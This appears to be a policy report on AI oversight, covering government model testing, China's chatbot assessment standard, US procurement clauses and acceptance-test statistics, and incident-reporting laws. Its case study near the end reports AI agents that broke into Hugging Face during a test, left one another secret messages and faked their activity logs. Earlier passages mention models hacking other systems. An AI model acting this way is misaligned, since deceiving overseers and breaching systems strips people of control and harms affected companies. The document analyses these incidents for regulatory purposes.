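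- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and that keep it from hacking or entering other systems
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work as intended
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the auditors and the internal teams

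The promise to keep models out of other systems followed disclosures by three of the companies (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Anthropic alone had reported four cases by then.

The accord covers monitoring during training, unlike the frameworks under the state laws, so an auditor could examine a model long before its release. But as in Illinois, the auditor checks only whether the controls work as the company intended. The auditor reports to the company's board, and none of the four layers requires anyone to publish the findings or send them to the government. Officials who want the findings would therefore need another way to require disclosure, such as a contract.

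Under the December deadlines, the companies are to hire their auditors a month before their minimum standards for technical controls are due, so the auditors may at first have only a roadmap for those controls to audit against. The companies will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by 31 January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

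Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord "morally binding". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described it as a start. The text says that it may later make sense to turn the steps into law. At the signing, Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Stan reports that the administration's AI task force, which Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs, held the meeting that produced the deadlines. The task force can ask the companies how the work is going, but the accord does not require them to show it the audits.

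### China's assessment before launch

China's rules for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require a security assessment and registration for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this includes most public chatbots. A company assesses its own service or hires someone to do it, then applies through the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. Officials can run their own tests before they approve the service. The rules don't apply to models that a company develops or uses but doesn't offer to the public in mainland China.

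The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in force since November 2025, sets out what the assessment should cover. It lists 31 risks in five groups, including political content, discrimination and violations of other people's rights. The tests of a chatbot's answers use three banks of questions.

| Test | Minimum size of the question bank | Minimum number of questions sampled | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
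| Are the answers acceptable? | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Does the service refuse questions it should refuse? | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Does it answer questions it should answer? | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The last test stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything sensitive. Its questions cover subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, which a cautious company might otherwise make its model avoid.

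The standard fixes the number of questions and the pass marks in advance, and American and British testers publish nothing comparable. But the marks are lenient for rare, serious harms. A service could give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions, or answer 15 of 300 questions that it should refuse, and still pass. The assessment also mainly covers what a chatbot says, so a model could meet every mark in the table and still be able to take over a company's network, as Mythos Preview did in the British simulation.

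Companies have found the process slow and hard to predict. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that the company's model had failed its first test for unclear reasons. The company asked its peers what to change, and the model passed on the second attempt, after months. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that agencies had formed to help companies prepare for the tests. A model prepared for a known kind of test may behave worse on questions the examiners didn't think of, so a pass is weaker evidence of safety than the percentages suggest.

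The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year. No Western government has put so many AI services through a compulsory check. With that many applications, officials probably rely heavily on the companies' own assessments and have little time to investigate how any one model works.

### Voluntary or compulsory access

Voluntary testing works best when the developer wants to know what is wrong. Its engineers can remove the safeguards, explain odd results and repair a flaw within a day, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT Agent. Government testers can also start without waiting for legislation. But the developer can refuse, restrict access or take a long time to supply a working version. A testing office that depends on the developer for future access also has a reason to publish little and soften its criticism.

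Companies take part in testing partly for commercial reasons. Ronald Lewis, head of cybersecurity governance at the security company Black Duck, told SecureWorld that taking part signals responsibility and stimulates demand for security products. These benefits give developers a reason to keep cooperating, but they may not submit the model that most needs testing.

Developers' strongest objection to wider access is security. A model without safeguards is an attractive target for theft, and each additional account, server or official with access makes theft or a leak somewhat more likely. The June order offers protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, and against insider threats, but a developer cannot easily check how well a government agency protects confidential information. Testing on the developer's own secure computers would reduce the risk, though the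 officials' questions would have to be hidden from the company.

Delay is a weaker objection if the government keeps to a fixed testing period. When competitors release new models every few weeks, even a month's wait can put a company at a commercial disadvantage if others don't have to wait. A rule that applied to every developer above a threshold would remove most of that disadvantage, at least among companies under the same government. Officials could also start testing an early version while the company finishes its own tests, then check only what changed. Diana Kelley, chief information security officer at Noma Security, told SecureWorld that a review should avoid becoming "a bottleneck or a checkbox exercise". China's system shows signs of both problems.

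The American approach has some of the disadvantages of a compulsory system but is less clear. Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside* describes doubts about what developers gain by granting early access. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, argues that the order rests on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking and accountability. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that by late June, the government's shifting plans for vetting models had left some in the industry longing for Biden-style regulation.

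Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argues in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* that the order provides the basis for a workable system but should have made it mandatory. Her argument is persuasive on access. A law could require developers to submit models above a published threshold, limit the time officials have for testing, and require officials to publish a short statement afterwards. It could leave the choice of tests to the testers, who need to change them faster than a legislature or a standards committee can. Developers would probably still cooperate in fixing flaws, since they benefit from learning about them before attackers do.

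## How public buyers ask for evidence and write it into contracts

A public buyer has the most influence before it signs a contract, so it has to decide by then what evidence it will need for as long as it uses the system.

Public buyers follow a fixed order. They classify the use by its stakes, ask for evidence in the tender, test the system on their own cases, write continuing duties into the contract, monitor the system, and then renew or end the contract. US federal rules address all these steps but leave most of the detail to each agency.

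### The US federal rules

Three memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, apply to most federal AI outside national security. M-25-21, issued in April 2025, covers how agencies use AI. M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), was issued the same day and covers how they buy it. M-25-22 applies to tenders issued from 30 September 2025, and to older contracts once an agency renews or extends them.

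The third memorandum, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04, 2025), adds rules for buying large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. It carries out President Trump's July 2025 order against "woke AI" and lapses in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs shared contracts for the whole federal government, has also written a standard AI clause, GSAR 552.239-7001. GSA published drafts in March and June 2026 and issued the final text at the end of September as a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its own regulations without formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on 19 October. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause remains policy until GSA withdraws it or makes it a formal rule, and that contracting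 officers may add it to existing contracts. GSA planned to put the clause into its main catalogue of commercial suppliers on 6 November, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

The clause applies when an LLM is a material feature of what the government is buying and government data goes into or comes out of the LLM. The clause overrides the seller's terms of service where the two conflict.

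### Safety, neutrality, data and rights of use

These rules mix four kinds of demand. An official should treat them separately, because a seller can fully meet one and provide no evidence on another.

| Demand | Example from the federal rules | Value as safety evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and performance | The seller reports changes that weaken the model's safeguards | Direct |
| Political neutrality | The seller documents, on request, how it tests for "unbiased AI principles" | Slight, apart from results on factual accuracy |
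| Data | The seller may not train commercial models on agency data without consent | None, though it protects confidential information |
| Rights of use | The March draft let agencies use the system for any lawful government purpose | None, and it could have weakened safeguards |

M-26-04 has two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to give accurate answers and admit uncertainty, which matters for safety if the model advises people on benefits or medicines. The second, ideological neutrality, forbids developers from deliberately building in partisan judgements. GSA removed most of the neutrality language from its final clause. The seller must now use "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise accuracy and objectivity, but the government may still test it for "unsolicited ideological content".

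Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement law at George Washington University, greeted the change with "Hallelujah" (Will 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that she didn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant and feared officials could use the phrase to exclude vendors. The vague wording could also reduce the safety evidence buyers receive, because a seller that expects officials to read its test results politically has a reason to share fewer of them. Buyers should therefore request accuracy and safety results under a separate heading.

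The dispute over rights of use was sharper. GSA released its first draft after what Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) calls the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic" over whether the government could use the company's models for all lawful purposes. The draft would have given every agency that right and barred AI systems from refusing requests because of the seller's own policies. GSA dropped both terms in June (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026). Had the terms survived, they would have undermined developers' safeguards, and a developer's tests of how often its model refuses dangerous requests would no longer have described the product that agencies were using.

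### Classify the use by its stakes

Under M-25-21, a use of AI is "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, such as those about housing, credit, jobs and access to government services. A use can be high-impact even if an official reviews every decision, which is sensible because a busy reviewer may approve whatever the system recommends.

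For high-impact uses, the agency must provide human oversight, offer affected people a remedy or appeal, and stop any use that does not meet the minimum requirements, according to the National Law Review. It must also complete an impact assessment, and M-25-22 requires agencies to demand enough information from sellers to complete it. The agency must therefore classify the use before it writes the tender. M-25-22 assigns this work to a team that can include specialists in procurement, security, privacy and civil rights, as well as the office that wants the system.

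Systems are classified by use, so the same product can have several classifications. A pensions office might buy an LLM to summarise letters, and staff might then start asking it which claims to reject. Because the office would not have bought anything new, no procurement rule would trigger a review. The contract should list the approved uses, and the agency should classify and test the system again before adding another.

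### Ask for evidence in the tender

M-26-04 requires agencies to request four things whenever they buy an LLM:

- the acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card
- guides and other resources for users
- a way for users to report bad outputs

Only the second is likely to contain test results, and a developer can usually satisfy it with a document already on its website. Hickok (2026) objects in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that OMB set no minimum level of detail for the cards. Her example is xAI, which sells Grok to federal agencies. The company released Grok 4 without a system card, and its card for Grok 4.1 does not contain the word "bias".

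An agency may ask for more if the planned use calls for it. M-26-04 suggests asking for the vendor's bias tests and methods, its instructions to the model, the outputs its filters block, and any changes a reseller has made. But it limits these extra requests to matters relevant to the two principles. An official worried about wrong drug doses, for example, should therefore rely on M-25-22 and the agency's own safety requirements. The tender should state the claim the agency needs to believe and request specific evidence about it. If CAISI has tested the model, the agency can also ask for the results.

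The tender should also award points for evidence. M-26-04 allows agencies to use sellers' disclosures when comparing bids, but only if the tender lists this among its criteria. Without such a criterion, a bidder that reports its failures gains nothing and looks worse than one that doesn't report them.

Under M-26-04, agencies should label the neutrality requirements as material to eligibility and payment, which makes it easier to end the contract if the seller refuses to correct a breach. An agency can usefully give the same status to a safety claim, such as a claim that the system will pass a stated test each time the seller changes the model.

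### Test the system on the agency's own cases

M-25-22 tells agencies to test proposed systems before awarding a contract, as far as practicable. For independent evaluations, the agency must use data it has defined itself. The data should resemble real use as closely as possible, and the seller should not be able to see it. The seller must provide enough access and time for the tests.

Suppose an agency wants a system that answers questions about benefits and is wrong at most 2% of the time. It draws 600 past questions at random, has experts determine the correct answers, and counts the system's errors. If the agency accepts up to 12 errors, which is 2% of 600, a system that is wrong 2.5% of the time would still pass about one time in four, because chance has a large effect on the error count in a sample of this size.

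The agency needs a limit so strict that an unacceptable system would rarely meet it by luck. Let *n* be the number of cases, *c* the highest number of errors the agency will accept, and *p* the system's true error rate. If the errors are independent, the chance of passing is the sum, for every *k* from 0 to *c*, of

C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Each term is the chance of exactly *k* errors, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* cases go wrong. For 95% confidence, the agency picks the largest *c* at which a system with a true error rate of 2% would pass no more than 5% of the time. With 600 cases, such a system makes 6 errors or fewer 4.4% of the time and 7 or fewer 8.7% of the time, so the limit is 6.

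This protects the agency, but good systems will often fail. A system with a true error rate of 1%, half of what the agency tolerates, makes 6 errors on average in 600 cases. It will make more than 6 errors, and so fail, about 39% of the time.

With 2,400 cases, the same calculation gives a limit of 36 errors, or 1.5% of the cases, compared with 1% in the smaller test. The limit can be closer to 2% because chance has less effect on the error rate in a larger sample. The system with a 1% error rate now makes 24 errors on average and fails the test less than 1% of the time.

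| True error rate | Chance of passing with 600 cases (limit 6) | Chance of passing with 2,400 cases (limit 36) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 97% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 61% | 99% |
| 1.5% | 20% | 54% |
| 2% | 4% | 4% |

The two tests protect the public equally well against a system that is wrong 2% of the time, but the extra 1,800 cases make the buyer much less likely to reject a good system. If grading takes five minutes a case, the extra cases require 150 hours of expert time, which is little for a national benefits service but perhaps too much for a small council.

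A small buyer may want to save money by letting a seller that fails try again, but with three attempts at the 600-case test, a system with a 2% error rate passes about 13% of the time. The buyer should set the number of attempts in the tender and use new cases for each.

Mistakes in the answer key can distort test results as much as a small sample can. If graders wrongly mark 1% of correct answers as errors, a system that is actually wrong 1% of the time will appear to be wrong almost 2% of the time, and it will nearly always fail. Two experts should review every answer marked wrong before the agency counts it as an error.

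A system can also pass the overall test and still do badly on one type of question. If 60 of the 600 questions are in Spanish and the system gets all of them right, its error rate in Spanish could still be as high as 5%. An agency that serves many Spanish speakers needs a separate, larger sample of questions in Spanish. It should also set a separate limit for dangerous errors, because this test gives the same weight to telling someone the wrong office hours as to telling them to stop claiming a benefit they live on.

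### Write continuing duties into the contract

The seller may replace the tested version within weeks, so the contract has to require the seller to keep providing evidence. The federal texts contain useful wording for this, though some of it appears only in GSA's June draft. They also leave gaps that a buyer can fill.

| Duty | Federal wording to start from | What a buyer may want to add |
|---|---|---|
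| Notice of changes | Final GSA clause: seven days for a change that increases bias, weakens safeguards or worsens performance | Advance notice of every new model version, with time to retest |
| Notice of incidents | Final GSA clause: 72 hours for a material violation of the clause | Serious failures of the same model at other customers |
| Testing and audit | M-25-22: access and time for independent evaluation | Access to the version that real users get |
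| Logs | June draft: logs preserved for 90 days after a security incident | Routine retention, a readable format and access on request |
| Return to an old version | M-25-22 encourages it when a new version fails | The old version stays available until the new one passes |
| Suspension | Final GSA clause: the government may suspend use at any time | No payment during a suspension for safety |

The seven-day notice has two weaknesses. A service that gives 10,000 answers a day could give 70,000 from a worse model before the agency hears about it. The seller also decides whether a change has made the model materially worse, so it may give no notice of a new version that it sincerely considers an improvement. The June draft also required at least 30 days' notice of planned material changes, such as replacing the LLM. Buyers whose contracts lack this requirement should ask for it, because an agency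 cannot retest a model that has already changed.

The June draft let the government suspend use only until the seller fixed the problem. The final clause strengthens the right to suspend by removing that limit. An agency will hesitate to use this right if it has no other way to do the work, so it should keep a fallback, such as staff who can still answer the questions or a second supplier.

M-25-22 also forbids contracts that would stop an agency from sharing a seller's testing methods and results internally. A buyer's contract could also allow sharing with other public bodies, so that councils considering the same product would not each have to discover the same flaw.

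### Monitor, renew or end

M-25-22 requires contract terms that let an agency evaluate a system regularly, such as quarterly or twice a year. Few agencies will want to repeat a 2,400-case test that often. A smaller routine check can detect a large decline, but slowly. Suppose an agency grades 100 random answers a month and investigates if it finds four or more errors. A system with a 1% error rate would trigger an investigation in about 2% of months. If the rate rose to 3%, it would trigger one in about 35% of months, so the agency would take almost three months on average to detect the change.

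User complaints can provide evidence faster. M-26-04 requires a channel for users to report bad outputs to the vendor, but Hickok objects that the vendor then decides what, if anything, to change. The memorandum partly addresses this objection by also directing agencies to set up their own process for staff to report breaches of the two principles. An agency should widen that process to include safety problems and open it to members of the public, who often see wrong answers first.

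Renewal is the buyer's best chance to ask for what the first contract left out, because the seller could again lose the business. Under M-26-04, agencies should add the new requirements to existing LLM contracts before extending them. M-25-22 recommends that agencies decide in advance what would make them stop using a system, such as higher costs or worse performance. Before the contract ends, the agency should obtain its data in a usable format, along with any logs and test results that an investigator or court might later need.

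### Guidance in Britain, the EU and Canada

Britain relies mainly on guidance. Its *Guidelines for AI procurement*, published in 2020, advise buyers to assemble a team with mixed skills, assess their data before tendering, and describe the problem they want solved instead of naming a product. The guidelines also warn against systems that nobody can explain and against dependence on one supplier. Central government departments must publish records of certain algorithmic tools under a separate transparency standard. The guidelines cover the early steps well, but buyers have to turn the advice into contract terms, including any duty for the supplier to give notice when a model changes.

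The EU model contractual clauses for AI give public buyers wording they can use to require evidence from suppliers. A group of public buyers supported by the European Commission revised the clauses in March 2025 to match the AI Act, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for other systems. The full version covers risk management, technical documentation, logs, human oversight and the buyer's right to audit. The clauses are optional, and buyers who use them attach them to an ordinary contract, which must still cover acceptance, payment and liability. They became more useful when the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, because buyers can require much of the same evidence by contract in the meantime.

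Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is a questionnaire that federal departments must complete before they use an automated system to make or support administrative decisions. It has more than 100 questions about the decision, the people affected, the data and the safeguards, and the score places the system at one of four impact levels. Higher levels bring stricter duties, such as expert review and having a human make the final decision. Departments must also publish the results. These requirements make classification harder to skip than if it relied on an official's judgement. But each department assesses its own project, and a low score is not evidence that the model works.

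### How far buyers follow the rules

Auditors have mostly checked whether agencies know what AI they use, a more basic question than what safety evidence they have. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in December 2023 that 20 of 23 agencies had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI. Fifteen of the 20 lists had missing or inaccurate entries.

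According to Hickok, civilian agencies had reported 2,133 uses of AI by the start of 2025. She adds that the government had published none of the next lists by their November 2025 deadline, and that the combined list was still incomplete in March 2026. In July 2025, GAO found that reported uses of generative AI at 11 agencies had risen from 32 to 282 in one year.

British departments were also slow to publish records under the transparency standard. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee found only 33 as of January 2025.

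There is less evidence about the purchases themselves. GAO reported in January 2026 that GSA and the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs did not systematically collect lessons from their AI purchases, so a contract term that one office worked out may never reach another. New rules also take time to reach contracting officers. OMB told agencies to update their purchasing policies for M-26-04 by 11 March 2026, but the Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026), which instructs its contracting officers, is dated 8 May.

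These findings cover lists, deadlines and lessons, but not how many contracts include the testing terms in M-25-22 or how often an agency has rejected a system because of a test. Hickok interviewed more than 20 procurement professionals, who all wanted independent evaluations and thought agencies should deal with risks before buying. This suggests that a lack of time, skill or bargaining power is a bigger obstacle than a lack of interest.

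### Where buyers are weak

Agencies often buy AI from a reseller or an integrator (a company that builds other firms' models into its own product), which may never have seen the developer's test results. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* describes a hypothetical 200-person company that sells a document tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. Under the March draft, it would have had to certify that its AI supplier, probably a far larger company, complied with the whole clause. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) likewise objected on the industry's behalf that most contractors are integrators or users and cannot guarantee or disclose what only the developer controls.

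GSA eased the burden in its final clause. The main contractor must use "best efforts" to vet its subcontractors, and the clause passes down only to companies that handle government data. That limit follows a principle Nvidia had proposed, that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". The principle suits data protection but works badly for safety evidence. If an integrator runs a licensed model on its own servers, the developer may never touch government data and so have no obligations to the agency, although it holds nearly all the test results. M-26-04 acknowledges that what an agency can learn through a reseller depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate. An agency can address this before it awards the contract by requiring each bidder to supply a signed commitment from the developer, listing the evidence and notices the developer will provide.

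Evidence requirements can also miss AI that is bundled into other software. M-25-22 exempts common commercial software with some AI inside it, such as a word processor that corrects grammar, if the product also has substantial uses without AI. A supplier can add a powerful assistant to such a product after an agency has bought it, without a new tender. Later rules cover more of these products. M-26-04 requires agencies to request information about LLMs inside other products, and GSA's final clause covers document and productivity tools in which an LLM is a material feature. An agency can also require that new AI features be switched off when they arrive, so that someone has to classify the use before staff start relying on it.

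Silent updates are harder to control by contract, because a reseller cannot report a change that it hasn't noticed. An agency can request a fixed version of the model and the date the developer will withdraw it. It can also test the system every week with the same hidden questions and investigate if the error rate jumps. An agency with enough staff can run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers. That model changes only when the agency changes it, but the agency has to supply its own safeguards and repairs.

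Low prices weaken public buyers' financial leverage over the largest developers. In September 2025 xAI agreed to supply Grok to federal agencies for 18 months at $0.42 per agency, and OpenAI charged $1 under a contract that ran until August 2026. These prices are good for taxpayers, but withholding such small payments would put little pressure on a developer. Low prices also reduce any remedy tied to the price. GSA's final clause limits what a contractor owes for decommissioning costs after a termination for cause to 25% of the affected order, which would be 25 cents on a $1 order.

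Even the US government had to soften the clause after companies objected. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw it, and *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) lists Microsoft and Nvidia among the other critics. GSA then replaced the duty to "ensure" that a model met the neutrality principles with a duty to make "reasonable efforts". Some of the changes were improvements, since nobody can guarantee that an LLM will always be accurate. But a town council has less bargaining power, so the same companies will probably answer its demands with their standard terms.

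Smaller buyers do better when they buy together through a central purchasing body, which can negotiate one set of evidence terms and run one large acceptance test, leaving each agency to add a sample of its own cases. The benefit depends on the central body doing the checking. GSA already offers agencies several companies' models through a shared platform, USAi, but according to Hickok, the government has acknowledged that it has no guardrails there "beyond those provided by our model providers".

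## How incidents are reported and what goes unreported

A contract can require a seller to warn a public buyer about problems with the buyer's own system. Contracts seldom cover failures at other customers or in the developer's own tests, so officials depend on incident-reporting laws to learn about those. They learned very little through these laws in 2026. According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, the public learned of recent incidents only from independent researchers, AI companies, companies that AI agents had broken into, and government evaluators.

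### The choices in a reporting scheme

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) studies incident reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation, rail and healthcare, and identifies seven choices that the designers of a reporting scheme have to make. The table applies these choices to California's SB 53, using the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

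| Choice | Options | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from incidents, or holding companies accountable | Some of both |
| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, staff, users, victims or others, to a regulator or another body | Developers must report to Cal OES, and members of the public may |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Safety, plus theft of model weights or tampering with them |
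| How far the risk has materialised | From a hazard, through a near miss, to actual harm | Almost always actual harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory for developers |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential |
| Action afterwards | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Cal OES reviews developers' reports and may pass them to other officials |

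A scheme's goal affects most of the other design choices. A scheme for learning needs people to report their own mistakes, which they are less likely to do if the reports can lead to fines. Wei and Heim found that few schemes pursue both goals, and suggest running separate ones. SB 53 penalises a large developer for failing to report an incident, but not for the incident itself. However, a report might lead the Attorney General to ask whether the company had followed its own safety framework, and the law penalises companies that don't.

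The range of people who can report also matters, because no single group sees every incident. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers, and one study estimated that its systems capture 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. California lets anyone report an AI incident through Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, but few ordinary users are likely to find it. In a European poll cited by Wei and Heim, 81% of consumers who reported a faulty product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a government agency. Chatbot users will probably complain to the company that runs the chatbot, so a regulator also needs to know what those complaints contain. Since 2023, China has required generative AI providers to offer users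 a reporting channel.

### What triggers a report under the state laws

California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same way. It is any of the following:

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
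4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The first three categories require actual harm. If someone stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report the theft under the first category until someone was hurt. The whistleblower provisions of the same California law, as reproduced by FindLaw, use a wider definition, but it doesn't determine what a company has to report. That definition also includes theft of weights that leads to property damage, and it covers less powerful models.

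California requires developers to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, counted from a different point. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) starts the period when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Illinois uses the same test of reasonable belief, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. This test makes it harder for a company to delay its report by leaving an internal investigation unfinished. In all three states, a developer that finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

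The report can be very short. It must state the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident was associated with internal use. Developers may send corrections or additions later, but these laws do not require a full account once the investigation is over.

Officials must review developers' incident reports and may forward them to other parts of government. The public will get only anonymised, combined figures, due each year from 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Someone choosing between AI products will not be able to tell from these figures which companies had incidents.

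### The EU's definition and deadlines

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. Where appropriate, they must also tell national authorities. The Act's definition, quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to:

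- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, which has drawn criticism from industry. The EU's list is still much broader than the American one, since a single serious injury counts and harm to property doesn't have to reach $1 billion. But it also mostly covers harm that has already happened.

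For signatories, the Code of Practice replaces "without undue delay" with fixed deadlines that vary by type of harm. The table lists them alongside the state deadlines.

| Rule | Deadline for the first report | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident |
| New York and Illinois | 72 hours | The developer has grounds for a reasonable belief that an incident occurred |
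| All three states, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | The developer discovers the danger |
| EU Code: serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The developer learns that its model was involved |
| EU Code: serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Same |
| EU Code: death | 10 days | Same |
| EU Code: serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | Same |

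The Code also requires updates at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. Wei and Heim recommend such phased reporting for severe incidents, because an early notice lets officials decide whether to respond while engineers are still investigating the cause. The state laws require only the early notice.

The European Commission has published a template for these reports. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission says that a company does not admit wrongdoing by filing a report. A separate duty in Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, and the Commission has drafted guidance and a different template for it.

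A developer that operates in all these places may have to report one incident to five bodies: one in California, one in New York, two in Illinois and the EU's AI Office. Governments could reduce this burden with a body like the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, which receives reports of pollution, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and sends each to the right federal agency.

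### The Hugging Face incident under these rules

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own agents were responsible. KQED reports that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. OpenAI also notified the EU's AI Office.

The first three of California's four categories of critical safety incident clearly do not apply, because nobody is known to have been hurt and the cost to Hugging Face was far below $1 billion. That leaves the fourth category, whose conditions Arnold and Llerena examined in July.

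The first condition is deception of the developer. Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might just have used every available means to complete their task, and the public did not yet know whether the agents had tried to hide anything. A later METR investigation found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. These findings make the case for deception considerably stronger.

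The incident must also fall outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour. This condition is probably met. OpenAI was testing hacking ability, but it had designed the test for a closed environment, and the plan did not include attacking a real company or deceiving OpenAI's own staff.

The hardest condition is that the agents' conduct must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena argue that an incident with limited financial damage and no injuries falls far short of the mass harm the law describes. But the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and OpenAI's agents did both. The condition concerns risk, so the damage does not have to be catastrophic. However, the law sets no baseline for judging whether a risk has "materially increased", and a developer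 can defend either answer.

California officials decided the incident did not qualify. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said it "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every security breach connected with an AI developer. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the break-in if Newsom had not vetoed it. The Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation.

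Cal OES's reading of the law is defensible, but the agency could apply it only because OpenAI and Hugging Face had already made the incident public. Without public disclosure, the developer alone would decide whether its incident qualified for reporting, and the state would have no chance to dispute a decision not to report. Arnold and Llerena write that officials often need more information to tell whether an incident involved deception or greater risk, and reports are meant to provide that information. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

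Had the incident qualified, OpenAI would have had to report it by 5 August at the latest, counting from its announcement. The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force, and they use the same definition, so they would have raised the same doubts. A report to Cal OES would have been confidential and could have been very short, so the public learned more from OpenAI's voluntary account than it would have from a filing that complied with SB 53.

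Legal commentators disagree about whether the EU AI Act required OpenAI to notify the AI Office. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, thinks the incident was reportable but future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, think the Act's definition arguably would not cover the incident.

The agents' conduct fits the words "incident or malfunctioning" well enough and led directly to the intrusion, but it is harder to show that it caused one of the listed harms. Nobody died or was injured. Hugging Face stopped the attack itself, so even if it counted as critical infrastructure, the disruption was hardly irreversible. A breach of fundamental rights would be easier to argue if the agents had exposed personal data, but Fischer and Presta write that most of the reported attacks did not. Damage to a company's computer systems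 could count as serious harm to property, though the Act doesn't define how serious the harm must be.

The Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. The guidelines are not binding, but OpenAI has signed the Code, which lists serious cybersecurity breaches and sets a five-day deadline for reporting them. OpenAI had therefore clearly committed to report, even if the Act itself was unclear. The Commission could not yet impose fines when OpenAI made its announcement. The AI Office later judged the company's disclosure insufficient and asked for more.

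### Incidents that came to light late

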